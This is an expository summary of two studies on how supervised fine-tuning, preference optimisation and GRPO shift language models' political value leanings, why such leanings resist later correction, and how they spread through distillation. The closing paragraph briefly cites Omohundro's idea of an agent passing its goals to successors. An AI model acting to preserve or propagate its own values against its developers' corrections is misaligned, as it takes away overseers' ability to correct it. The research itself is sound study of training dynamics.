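Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, took four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that had not yet been trained for chat. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When they trained the smallest Llama on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of the training. With another dataset, Alpaca,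 the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, and the probability of a supporting answer rose by 0.15.

The next stage is usually *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that it rarely changed the values set earlier by much, though some shifts were sizeable. Support on climate change rose by 0.27 with one algorithm, SimPO, but by only 0.01 with another, DPO.

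Their explanation is that the better and worse answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so training on them does little to change the model's values. When they made artificial pairs that clearly differed in values, preference optimisation did change the models' values. The earlier stability therefore came at least partly from the data, and a developer can't assume it will hold with a different dataset.

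Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that the method matters too. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They counted the model's answers that matched either majority, and the share of these that matched one chosen group was the model's agreement score. A score of 0.5 means the model leans toward neither group.

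They first used supervised fine-tuning to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and then tried to bring them back to 0.5. A second round of supervised fine-tuning succeeded from every starting point, using a mixture with 40% to 60% Democratic answers. After DPO on a balanced mixture, the models stayed close to their starting scores. Moving the most extreme models to the middle with DPO required a mixture with a clear majority of answers from the other side.

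Some starting points never reached 0.5 on training paths that included GRPO, whatever mixture the researchers used. GRPO has a model produce several answers to a question and strengthens those that earn more reward than the rest. If the model gives the same answer almost every time, the rewards hardly differ and the training has little effect. A strong preference can therefore persist through this kind of training even if the model has no preference about its own future values.

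Models with similar leanings could also differ in how easily those leanings changed. Liu and colleagues compared models that had leaned Republican since the first stage of training with models that began neutral and acquired the leaning later. On two-stage training paths, an intervention called Override, applied at runtime, flipped about 2% of answers in models with the older leaning and 10% in those with the newer one. An intervention that changed the models' weights flipped 20% and 36%, respectively. A utility function fitted to the answers before these interventions could be similar for both groups and would not show which values were easier to change.

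Trained preferences can also spread to other models. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the outputs of the opinionated models, a process called *distillation*. The smaller models acquired the same preferences even though the training material contained no explicit questions about opinions. Omohundro expected an agent to write down its goals so that its successors could share them, but these preferences spread without being written down, through examples that the developers had chosen for other purposes.
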